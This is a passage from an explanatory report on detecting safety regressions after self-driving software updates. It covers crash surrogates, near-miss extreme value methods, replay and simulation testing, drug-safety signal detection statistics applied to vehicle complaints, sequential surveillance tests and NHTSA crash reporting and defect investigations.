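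### Hard braking

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares crashes with hard braking on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. The crashes come from ten years of police reports, and Google's Android Auto recorded the hard braking in September 2025. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did.

After adjusting for road type, lanes and ramps, Li and colleagues found significantly more crashes on stretches of road with more hard braking in both Virginia and California. But the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as much hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. These results differ too much for a developer to use either figure to convert a change in braking into a change in crashes.

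The study also compares roads, which is a different problem from comparing software. One stretch of California freeway, where ramps from two busy freeways meet, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the state's freeway average. Drivers brake and crash there because the layout is difficult. That doesn't mean software that brakes harder on an ordinary road is more dangerous.

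*Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) notes that earlier research generally supports using hard braking and other sudden movements to predict crash risk. That research mostly concerns human drivers, who may brake hard because they follow too closely or look away. Software may brake hard because its engineers made it more cautious.

### Takeovers, violations and light contacts

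There seems to be no study of comparable size on how well human takeovers, traffic violations or light contacts predict crashes.

Takeovers depend on the driver as well as the software. If drivers trust a new version more, they will intervene less even if it is no safer. Volunteers' records, such as the Tesla tracker, also depend on what drivers choose to log. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that copies the scene into a simulation when a safety driver takes over, then lets the software continue to see whether it would have handled the situation. The developer can then discard unnecessary takeovers, but the method can't find cases in which the driver should have taken over and didn't.

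A total count of traffic violations is a poor surrogate for crashes, because a fall in minor ones, such as stopping slightly over a line, could hide a rise in running red lights. Some violations are worth counting even when nobody is hit, such as passing a stopped school bus, which endangers children. For the rules it considers most important, Waymo compares the predicted number of violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target, according to Favarò and colleagues. Reviewers also examine a sample of individual events.

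The argument for counting light contacts comes from the "safety pyramid", which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) uses to relate near misses to crashes of increasing severity. Fewer light contacts would mean fewer deaths if the proportions between the layers stayed fixed, but an update can change them because different faults can cause the events in different layers. For example, an update that improves parking could halve a fleet's light contacts without reducing freeway crashes. Proportions from human drivers may not apply either, since Scanlon and colleagues report that even rear-end crashes happen differently when the car in front is automated.

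A developer could test a surrogate on its own past releases, but there are usually too few crashes to do so. Suppose 20 releases each drove 24 million miles and their true crash rates varied by about 10%. At Waymo's rate, each would have about 16 injury crashes, and chance alone would typically shift that count by 25%. Even a surrogate that tracked the true rates perfectly would correlate with the recorded rates at only about 0.37, which is too weak to distinguish reliably from chance with 20 releases.

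### Estimating crashes from the worst near misses

Extreme value methods use the severity of each near miss and extrapolate from the worst ones to collisions, without assuming a fixed number of near misses per crash. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko applied these methods to road junctions in 2006, using post-encroachment times to estimate right-angle crashes.

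A common version of the method has five steps:

1. Record the shortest time to collision in each near miss and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are more dangerous and zero is a collision.
2. Choose a threshold *u*, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the near misses above it.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed the threshold. The curve has a scale σ, which sets its spread, and a shape ξ, which sets how quickly its tail thins out.
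4. Calculate the probability that a near miss above the threshold reaches zero: R = (1 + ξ(0 − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. Multiply R by the number of these near misses per million miles.

With *u* at −1.5, σ at 0.4 and ξ at −0.2, R is about 1 in 1,000. A fleet with 700 such near misses per million miles would have about 0.7 crashes over the same distance. If only ξ changed, to −0.25, R would be about 1 in 65,000, and the predicted crash rate would be 64 times lower. At −0.3, the curve ends before it reaches zero, so the predicted rate is zero. A small error in the shape of the tail can therefore change the predicted crash rate by far more than the difference between two software versions.

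In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared crash predictions from simulated near misses with real crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, once with fixed rules for drivers' behaviour and once with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The rule-based simulation gave no usable predictions. The trained model's predictions for all five junctions fell within the 95% range for the real crash rate.

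This is weaker support than it sounds. The five junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years, so the ranges were wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. The predictions also depended heavily on how Liu and colleagues fitted the curve. At one junction, where the actual rate was one crash a year, fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results gave 1.79, while fitting all five hours together gave 0.01.

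Betschinske and colleagues report better results from real driving. Åsljung and colleagues applied extreme value methods to recordings of ordinary driving and estimated collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. They needed far less driving than a standard test would, but their estimates depended on which measure of danger they chose. Robotaxis already collect suitable data. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that used automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

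To compare two versions, a developer could fit the curve separately to each one's near misses. This could correctly credit a version whose near misses are more frequent but milder. The method still assumes that crashes are near misses that went slightly worse. A car that never detects an obstacle drives straight into it, perhaps with no run of near misses beforehand. A version with that fault could have the same near misses as the old one until its first crash.

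### Replaying recorded drives

Replay gives both versions the same recordings, so differences in roads, weather and traffic can't distort the comparison. Only the recordings on which the versions differ help show which is better. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 hazards, and the new version does worse in ten and better in two. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the new version about 2% of the time. Engineers can also examine those twelve recordings individually.

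When a recorded drive is replayed to test a new software version, the other road users can't react to what the new version does. Waymo considers simple replay "insufficient" for this reason. If the new version brakes a second earlier than the car originally did, the van behind may hit it in the replay because the van keeps its recorded speed, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide a danger. A version that edges too far into a junction may appear safe because the recorded cyclist rides straight on, although a cyclist who saw the car do this might have swerved into traffic.

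Replay is most useful for testing individual parts of the system, such as checking that the new version still detects every pedestrian. It is less useful for testing what happens after the car acts on what it detects. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), practitioners explain that they struggle to measure how a detection error affects the rest of the drive when the car's actions don't change its later inputs.

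Recordings also go out of date. Betschinske and colleagues warn that if a developer changes or moves the sensors, earlier recordings may no longer represent what the new car would detect. Older recordings can also become less relevant as traffic changes.

### Simulated scenarios

In closed-loop simulation, the simulated traffic reacts to the car. To turn the results into a crash rate, the developer has to know how often the fleet encounters each scenario. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and colleagues that lists the scenarios, estimates how often each occurs, simulates the system's response and adds up the expected harm. The table applies this method to a hypothetical fleet.

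| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Old version: crash risk per encounter | New version: crash risk per encounter | Expected crashes per million miles, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car merges | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| A pedestrian steps out | 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 | 0.10 → 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 0.30 → 0.35 |

The new version has about 17% more crashes overall. If the developer had left out the pedestrian scenario, the new version would have appeared to halve the crash rate.

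Even when a scenario is in the suite, a car may fail at values between the ones engineers test. For example, it may stop for pedestrians walking at three and five miles per hour but not at four. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that performance does not always change smoothly between tested values, and they found no agreed standard for how much of the range a suite must cover.

Unrealistic simulation can cause false confidence and false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* maps 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator with convincing images may still have simulated drivers who react unrealistically in an emergency.

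In the Leeds study, Liu and colleagues' trained model produced realistic near misses but badly wrong crash rates. Its simulations implied 47,304 crashes a year at one junction that actually had fewer than three, and they produced no crashes at three of the other junctions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too few real crashes to reproduce how people cause them.

According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the robotaxi developer Waabi reports a 99.7% "realism score" from paired tests that compare how its software drives in simulation and in the real world. Other companies don't share similar measurements. This score is useful, but good agreement in ordinary driving could hide large errors in the rare situations that lead to crashes.

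Waymo (2026) uses a generative model to create camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). One simulation begins with a real event and continues into an invented one, in which the car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way. This helps with situations missing from the recordings, but the rarer the situation, the fewer real examples engineers have for checking the simulation.

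Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes using one simulator both to train and to test its driving software. The software, the simulator and a "Critic" that evaluates the driving are all part of a system built around the same foundation model. Sharing a model lets improvements spread quickly, but an error in it could affect both the driving and the evaluation. A new version may also do better in simulation partly because it has adapted to the simulator's quirks. A developer can check for this by testing the new version on real events kept out of the training data.

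### Running the new version silently

Shadow mode tests the new version in current traffic by feeding it live sensor data while the old version drives. Suppose a fleet meets a certain situation once every 100,000 miles, and the new version would mishandle it one time in 20. If the whole fleet drove four million miles a week with the new version in shadow mode, it would meet the situation about 40 times, and the new version would choose the wrong action about twice.

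*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives some evidence that silent running can reveal faults that isolated tests miss, though it studied embodied agents, such as robots, rather than cars. In each run of the experiment, silent running caught on average eight more faults in how the system retried failed actions and 17 more departures from the system's policies. It caught no additional faults in how the system recovered from errors, because isolated tests found them all.

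Silent running becomes unreliable once the two versions disagree. If the new version would have stopped at a junction but the old one drives on, a second later the new version is receiving data from the middle of a junction it would not have entered, so its next decisions reveal little about how it would have driven. The developer can start a simulation from the moment of disagreement, but then has to rely on simulated traffic. Counting disagreements doesn't show whether the new version is less safe, because many are harmless, such as braking slightly earlier for a red light.

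### How Waymo uses these tests to approve a release

According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo predicts a release's collision rate by combining real collisions and near collisions with simulations of how such events could have turned out. Reviewers compare the prediction with human drivers and earlier releases, and try to connect any change to specific engineering work. They separately test how well the software avoids collisions when another road user creates the danger. One benchmark for this test is a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver.

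The collision-avoidance tests have pass marks for groups of scenarios, so a group could pass even if the car does worse in one scenario. Reviewers also get a "hillclimbing report" on measures that engineers can track from release to release. This report could show a small decline early, but it is not one of the twelve formal criteria.

Favarò and colleagues give no target values, so outsiders can't tell how large a predicted regression must be to stop a release. They also state that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single number, so the final decision depends partly on judgement. Betschinske and colleagues found no method that could fully replace driving on real roads. Waymo's August 2025 release passed the company's checks, and some of its cars then drove past stopped school buses.

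## Incident reports and the methods of drug safety

Simulation and counts of near misses cover only the failures engineers have thought to look for. Engineers learn of other failures when a passenger, an owner or a bystander complains. Drug regulators have worked with similar complaints for decades, and their methods can identify a possible hazard without a count of how many people took the drug. The same methods work on complaints about software versions. But they measure reporting, which can change after an update even if the risk doesn't.

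### Reports without a count of users

Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects. By 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was receiving about two million reports a year on drugs, devices, food and other products, according to its white paper *Data Mining at FDA*. Many side effects go unreported, and the reports give little idea of how many people took a drug without trouble. Everyone in a database of side-effect reports took some drug and had some problem, so there are no untreated people to compare them with, as *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) points out.

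A regulator that collects complaints about a fleet has the same gap in its data. The number of reports on a version depends on how much people used it, how often it went wrong and how likely they were to report a failure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates the same three factors in counts of AI incidents. If reports double after an update, any one of the three may have doubled, or all three may have risen by 26% each.

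### The two-by-two table

Disproportionality analysis can be used when exposure data are missing. It checks whether one kind of complaint makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. If a carmaker has 200 reports on a new version and 1,500 on older ones, the analysis compares the complaint's share of the 200 with its share of the 1,500.

| | Unexpected braking | Other complaints | Total |
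|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 12 (*a*) | 188 (*b*) | 200 |
| Older versions | 30 (*c*) | 1,470 (*d*) | 1,500 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the formulas for the usual measures. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [*a*/(*a*+*b*)] / [*c*/(*c*+*d*)] = 6% / 2% = 3.0

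The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (12 × 1,470) / (188 × 30) ≈ 3.1

The two are close when the complaint makes up a small part of the reports. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 1.6 to 6.2.

A chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the difference. Braking accounts for 42 of the 1,700 reports, so if the version made no difference, about 4.9 of the new version's 200 reports would mention it. The chi-squared value measures how far all four counts are from those expected under this assumption. Here it is about 11.7, and chance alone would produce a value that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tables. Yates's correction, an adjustment for small counts, lowers it to 10.1. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, called a result a signal if it had at least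 three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. The braking reports are well above all three thresholds.

The *information component* (IC) is the logarithm, to base 2, of the observed count divided by the expected one. It is zero when the two match and rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. For the braking reports, 12/4.9 is 2.4 and the IC is about 1.3. (The ratio is 2.4 and not 3.0 because the expected count includes the new version's own reports.) A common variant, which *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* sets out, adds 0.5 to both counts to steady the result when they are small:

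IC = log₂[(12 + 0.5) / (4.94 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.2

lower 95% limit ≈ IC − 3.3/√12.5 − 2/12.5^1.5 ≈ 0.2

The lower limit is above zero, so this measure also gives a signal, though only just.

### Shrinking estimates from small counts

When counts are small, the ratio of observed to expected reports can be misleadingly large. If the expected number of reports is 0.01 and one arrives, the ratio is 100, but the report may be a coincidence. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) addressed this problem in the FDA's database, where the table of drugs and side effects had millions of cells and most held a 0 or a 1. It used empirical Bayes, which uses the whole table to estimate how much the ratios typically vary, then pulls each ratio towards the typical value, more strongly when there are fewer reports.

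The FDA's version of the method describes the typical ratios with a mixture of two gamma distributions, but one is enough to show how the shrinking works. Suppose the prior estimated from the table is centred on a ratio of 1, with both parameters equal to 2. The new estimate is then (2 + observed)/(2 + expected). For the braking reports that is 14/6.9, or about 2.0, down from 2.4. For the single report it is 3/2.01, or about 1.5, down from 100. In the FDA's data, the method shrinks even a ratio of 10,000 almost to 1 when it is based on a single report.

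A common rule is to flag a combination only if the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2. With the prior above, the lower end for the braking reports is about 1.2, so the 12 reports are a signal by the PRR, ROR and IC, but not by this rule. As with a canary's metrics, a carmaker should choose its measure and threshold in advance.

### What a ratio of 3 does and doesn't establish

In the example, unexpected braking makes up a larger share of the reports on the new version than chance would easily explain, but this does not show that the new version brakes unexpectedly more often.

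Suppose the older versions drove 100 million miles and the new one 40 million. Both then have 0.3 braking reports per million miles, and the ratio is high because other complaints fell by two-thirds, from 14.7 per million miles to 4.7. The update may have fixed something that used to annoy people. If the new version drove only 10 million miles, the two-by-two table would be the same, but braking reports would have risen fourfold, to 1.2 per million miles.

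The method can also miss a general regression. If an update doubles every kind of failure, each kind of complaint keeps the same share of the total, and all the ratios stay at 1.

Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a first screening, and someone then has to read the reports. For a drug, a reviewer checks the patient's history and whether the timing makes sense. A carmaker may be able to do better, because it can retrieve the sensor data for some or all of the 12 drives and check whether there was anything to brake for. If eight of the cars braked for a shadow under a bridge, the carmaker has found a fault whatever the ratio is.

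### How reports mislead

Publicity can create a signal by itself. Suppose braking makes up four of the 200 reports on the new version, or 2%, the same share as before. A news story about the new version then prompts eight more owners to report braking problems. The count becomes 12 out of 208 and the ratio rises to 2.9, although the cars' behavior has not changed.

New products also tend to attract more reports, which drug researchers call the Weber effect. If people report every kind of problem twice as often in the weeks after an update, the shares and the ratio stay the same, but reports per mile double. In practice, reporting may increase more for some problems than for others. For example, an owner may complain about sharper braking in the first week and be used to it by the sixth.

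A common complaint can hide a rarer one, which is called masking. If the update also breaks the touchscreen and 300 owners report it, the share of braking reports falls to 12 out of 500 and the ratio drops from 3.0 to 1.2. Reports about older versions can also cause masking. If one of those versions had a well-known braking fault that brought in 60 extra reports, braking would make up 5.8% of the comparison group and the ratio would be about 1.0. Analysts can look for masking by repeating the calculation without the dominant complaint or the version with the well-known fault.

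*Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* also lists indication bias, in which a drug is blamed for an event that the illness caused. In a fleet, where a version drives can create the same bias. If a version is the first to use freeways, owners will send in complaints about freeways, and the software may be blamed for problems caused by the roads.

Checking many combinations also produces false alarms. A carmaker that checks 50 kinds of complaint on each of 20 versions runs 1,000 tests. If nothing is wrong, a rule that flags every ratio whose 95% interval lies above 1 will flag about 25 of them. Tan and colleagues describe likelihood-ratio tests that account for this. The analyst finds the highest score across all kinds of complaint, then simulates many tables with the same totals but no real association. The score counts as a signal only if few of the simulated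 tables contain a higher one.

### How often signals prove real

Evans and colleagues tried their rule on the 15 drugs new to the British market that had the most reports. It produced 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Regulators already knew about 70% of these as side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The large share of known side effects is good evidence that the method finds real ones, but five out of six signals gave regulators no new lead. These percentages may differ for a software version that is only weeks old, because fewer of its real faults would already be known.

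*Ten years of vaccinovigilance in Italy* reports that investigators failed to confirm most potential vaccine signals between 2008 and 2017. Cutroneo and colleagues add that regulators rarely act on disproportionality alone, and that disproportionality ratios correlate only weakly with the true relative risk, even for known side effects.

The method has also had successes. In the 2010–11 flu season, reports of fever-related seizures in young children stood out for the vaccine Fluzone. This was the first vaccine signal that the FDA found through its empirical Bayes method alone. A later analysis of device reports showed that the method could also have flagged fractures in a type of defibrillator lead in March 2006, ten months before the FDA noticed them. That result is weaker, because the analysts already knew which product and fault to look for.

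The FDA case closest to a comparison of two software versions concerns the drugs propylthiouracil and methimazole, which doctors had used interchangeably for over 60 years in children with an overactive thyroid. Reports of severe liver injury stood out strongly for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole, and the intervals for the two drugs did not overlap. Doctors now largely restrict propylthiouracil to women in the first three months of pregnancy. Both drugs treated the same disease, so the disease was unlikely to explain the difference. Even so, Cutroneo and colleagues list comparing the safety of different drugs as a common misuse of report data, because people may report on the drugs differently. Two versions of the same software are more alike than two drugs, but people may still report on them differently because one is newer.

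### Vehicle complaints

In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues applied a related method to about two million complaints that US vehicle owners had sent to NHTSA since 1995. For each model and type of component, they compared complaint shares over the past year with a norm. They multiplied the difference by the logarithm of the number of complaints, so that a few complaints could not produce a high score. They flagged a model when its score stayed high over 180 days, which produced 15,490 flags.

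Jones and colleagues checked the results against General Motors' 2014 recalls for ignition switches that could slip out of position, stall the engine and disable the airbags. The method flagged 19 of the 24 affected models, on average 7.4 years before the recall. If regulators had acted on those flags, they might have prevented many deaths.

But the study has no comparison with similar models that had sound switches. The 1,882 models in the results had about eight flags each, and half of the flags lasted more than 448 days, so a flag for electrical trouble at some time before 2014 could be common among ordinary cars. Jones and colleagues narrowed the search to flags whose summaries mentioned the ignition, but some of those summaries described broader electrical problems. They also count flags from 2001 to 2007 as coming from the period when General Motors knew about the fault, although they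 date that knowledge to 2004 or 2005. They acknowledge that this is their only detailed test and that the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The formula as published also has a problem. It compares a model's share of all complaints about, say, engines with engines' share of all complaints. A best-selling model would have a large share of engine complaints simply because so many of its vehicles are on the road, which is the effect Jones and colleagues wanted to remove. The reporting ratio avoids this by comparing engines' share of one model's complaints with their share of all other models' complaints.

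The method would need changes before it could detect a bad update. A 180-day window covers about four software versions if each lasts six weeks. The analysis sorts complaints by make, model and component, not by software version, so an analyst would have to infer the version from the date. The component categories also suit software failures poorly. From about 2015, flags rose sharply in the category "Other or Unknown", which mostly held electronics, sensor and software failures that involved several parts. Owners whose cars brake for no reason could file complaints under either brakes or collision avoidance, which splits the reports and weakens the signal.

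### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents have even less information on exposure. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the OECD's monitor gathers its cases from news media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the AI Incident Database reflects the collisions that companies testing autonomous vehicles must report to California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded zero to four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while companies reported zero to 22 collisions a month to California. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.20 at best, which was still not statistically significant.

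Abraham and colleagues then used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some mismatch is natural, since journalists cover dramatic events and California's rules cover minor bumps. But anyone tracking the safety of these cars through the news-based record would have learned almost nothing about their collisions. Incidents also reached the database an average of 170 days after they happened, and a developer may have replaced the software several times by then.

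Incidents per mile fell, based on California's mileage figures, while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues think this suggests that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time.

They also argue that experts can draw useful conclusions from the database by adding what they know about where companies operate. In their demonstration, they assume that developers rarely make their cars less safe, because it would be bad for business. That assumption may be reasonable for explaining a decade of growth, but the same reasoning can't be used to detect a safety regression, because it assumes regressions are rare.

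### Watching a known population

In active surveillance, analysts look for harms themselves instead of waiting for reports. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink uses electronic health records, so its analysts know how many children received each vaccine and how many later went to hospital. Because they check the figures every week, they use sequential tests to control the peeking problem described under staged rollouts.

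Abraham Wald's classic sequential test requires the analyst to specify the suspected rate ratio in advance, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains. A test set up to detect a doubling takes longer than necessary when the true ratio is five. Martin Kulldorff's maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) removes this requirement by using the rate ratio that best fits the data at each check.

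Suppose the old rate predicts μ events by a certain date and *c* have happened. If the true rate ratio is *r*, these data are *r*^*c* × e^(−(*r*−1)μ) times as likely as they would be with no change. That expression is largest when *r* = *c*/μ. Putting this value in and taking the logarithm gives the test's score:

LLR = *c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

If *c* is no higher than μ, the score is zero, because the test looks only for increases. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the remaining steps. Before surveillance starts, the analyst calculates a critical value from the accepted false-alarm rate, the number of checks and the expected amount of data. The alarm sounds the first time the score exceeds this value. The critical value must be higher than in Wald's test, because choosing the best-fitting ratio at each check makes chance increases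 look more convincing.

If a fleet's old rate is Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, we expect 20 crashes at that rate in about 30 million miles. If the test runs for that distance with a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is about 3.6. The table shows how many crashes would trigger an alarm at two points under this test and under a Wald test that uses the earlier threshold of 20 and looks for a doubling of the rate.

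| Miles on the new version | Crashes predicted at the old rate | Crashes needed for an alarm: MaxSPRT | Crashes needed for an alarm: Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 million | 8 | 17 | 16 |

Compared with Wald's test, MaxSPRT detects a large increase in risk slightly sooner but takes slightly longer to detect a doubling, which Wald's test was designed for. If the update doubled the risk, MaxSPRT will typically raise an alarm after about 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks of driving at four million miles a week. If the risk rose by only 20%, the test will usually reach its planned end without an alarm.

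### Seizures after a combined vaccine

A combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV) spares children one injection. Fever-related seizures, which are frightening but usually harmless, are a possible side effect. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* pooled clinical trial results and found no significant difference in vaccine-related seizures between the combined vaccine and the older vaccines.

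Surveillance after the vaccine went into general use found an increase in seizures. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* reports 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses (95% interval 2.6 to 5.6), or about one per 2,300 doses, seven to ten days after vaccination. Another study estimated a relative risk of 2.2 (interval 1.04 to 4.65) between days 5 and 12.

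The trials probably missed the increase because they were too small. If the combined vaccine roughly doubled the risk, then the risk with separate injections was also around four per 10,000. Detecting a doubling from that level takes about 42,000 children in each group, according to the formula for comparing two versions. Pre-release tests of a new software version can likewise be too small to detect that it is less safe.

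US vaccine advisers had stated a preference for the combined vaccine in 2007. They withdrew that preference in 2008 because of the surveillance data, according to *Varicella vaccination in Europe*. In *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases*, an expert panel considered the same risk and still recommended the combined vaccine for the first dose, because it judged the benefits much greater. Likewise, detecting a regression in a fleet doesn't settle what to do about it, because an update that causes a few more minor collisions may also prevent serious ones.

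### Self-controlled case series

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the event, and compares the event rate just after exposure with the rate in the rest of the same person's record. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) used this design in *Febrile Seizures and Measles-Containing Vaccines in China*, with separate risk windows of 0–6, 7–13, 14–27 and 28–42 days after vaccination.

Suppose 100 children each had one seizure in the year they were vaccinated. If vaccination had no effect, about two of the 100 seizures would fall in any given seven-day window. If eight fell in the second week after vaccination, the relative incidence would be (8/7) / (92/358), or about 4.4. Lasting differences between children can't bias the result. The design also needs no unvaccinated group, so researchers can use it for a vaccine that nearly every child receives.

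This method is closely related to comparing each car with itself before and after an update, but it assumes that the extra risk is temporary. A vaccine's extra risk ends after a few weeks, and the child's later record shows the normal rate. A software version stays on the car until the next one replaces it, so data on the old version usually come only from before the update.

The design works better when an update is rolled back or when its risk is temporary. A rollback creates periods on the old version both before and after the new one, so comparing them with the period on the new version cancels out any steady trend. The risk may be temporary if drivers need time to learn how the updated car behaves. An analyst could then compare each car's first two weeks on a version with its later weeks on the same version. In both cases, cars that are written off can still bias the result, as in the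 Autosteer comparison.

### When the whole fleet updates at once

A developer that updates every car within days leaves no control group on the old version. Health agencies face the same problem when they vaccinate a whole population, and they can use past data for comparison instead. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly MaxSPRT checks that compare illnesses after vaccination with earlier background rates. The crash example above likewise uses the old version's crash rate as its baseline.

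A changing background rate can produce misleading results. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers first tested their method, they included an old whooping-cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the results suggested the opposite. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, seizure rates in the raw data had strong trends over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A fleet could have the same problem if its cars get better at detecting light contacts.

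MaxSPRT doesn't protect against this, because it controls only the false alarms that come from chance and repeated checking. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error* combines it with empirical calibration, in which analysts run the same comparison on outcomes that the product can't affect. For a fleet of cars, these might include other drivers hitting the cars while they are parked and switched off. If such collisions also seem to rise by 30% after the update, something other than the software can produce a rise of that size, so a 30% rise in other crashes is much weaker evidence that the update made the cars less safe.

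The few days of the switch can still provide a concurrent comparison if the developer randomises the order in which cars update. If a fleet that drives four million miles a week switches over steadily in seven days, each version covers about two million miles that week. Each would have only one or two injury crashes, but an event 100 times as common would happen more than 130 times on the old version, which is ample for detecting a doubling in its rate.

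*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume the data from earlier checks will not change. Crash records do change, for example when an injury comes to light weeks later or a company removes duplicates. If the developer simply recalculates the score with the revised data, the stated false-alarm rate may no longer hold.

The great advantage of fleets over medicine is that the developer's logs can give the exact mileage for every version. The developer can then calculate rates of crashes or hard braking directly, so it has little reason to rely on reporting ratios for them. Mileage does not correct for publicity or the Weber effect, since reports per mile still depend on people's willingness to report. These biases don't affect events that the car records itself, because nobody has to report them.

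Disproportionality analysis is more useful for failures that the logs don't label, such as a car that drops passengers on the wrong side of a busy road. It can also help regulators and researchers who have complaints but no mileage data. Each complaint would need to include the exact software version, but US vehicle complaints mostly come from owners, who may not know it. A regulator could find the version by checking each car's identification number and the date against the developer's update records.

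## Defect investigations, recalls and rules on updates

A regulator usually has to open an investigation before it can see a developer's update records. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation investigates and decides whether a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The defect may be years old or may have arrived with a recent update. A successful investigation can identify the exact version at fault and explain how the fault worked, but it seldom produces a crash rate for that version or the one before it.

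### How the agency learns of a fault

Many investigations begin with complaints that owners send to NHTSA, but manufacturers receive far more complaints than the agency does. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no visible reason. It counts 1,182 incidents from complaints to the agency and 25,731 from Tesla's records, about 22 times as many.

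Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. The agency opened a review 16 days later, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

Manufacturers must also file quarterly early-warning reports with counts of deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and similar events. They sort these counts by model, model year and component, so a bad software version does not stand out. In the sudden-braking investigation, both columns for early-warning reports contain zeros.

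For automated vehicles and driver assistance, the fastest official source is the crash reporting that NHTSA requires under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order covers crashes in which the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies report many of these systems' less serious crashes monthly.

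A company can ask NHTSA to keep the version of its automation system confidential, so the agency may know which version was involved in a crash when the public does not. The crash report form omits both mileage and the date the version was released.

In spring 2026, NHTSA declined to add total mileage to the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to compare technologies. The agency can still ask for mileage once it is investigating. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order, which runs until April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

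A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report an automated car's crash if another vehicle hit it, the damage was under $1,000 and none of the more serious criteria applied. A fleet's count of reported crashes could drop that month even if its cars drove as before.

Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that it had received several months or more after the crashes (Shepardson, 2025, *U.S. probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025). With delays that long, a regulator watching for a rise in crashes after an update would see few reports at first, then a batch about a version that most cars may no longer run.

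### From complaint to investigation

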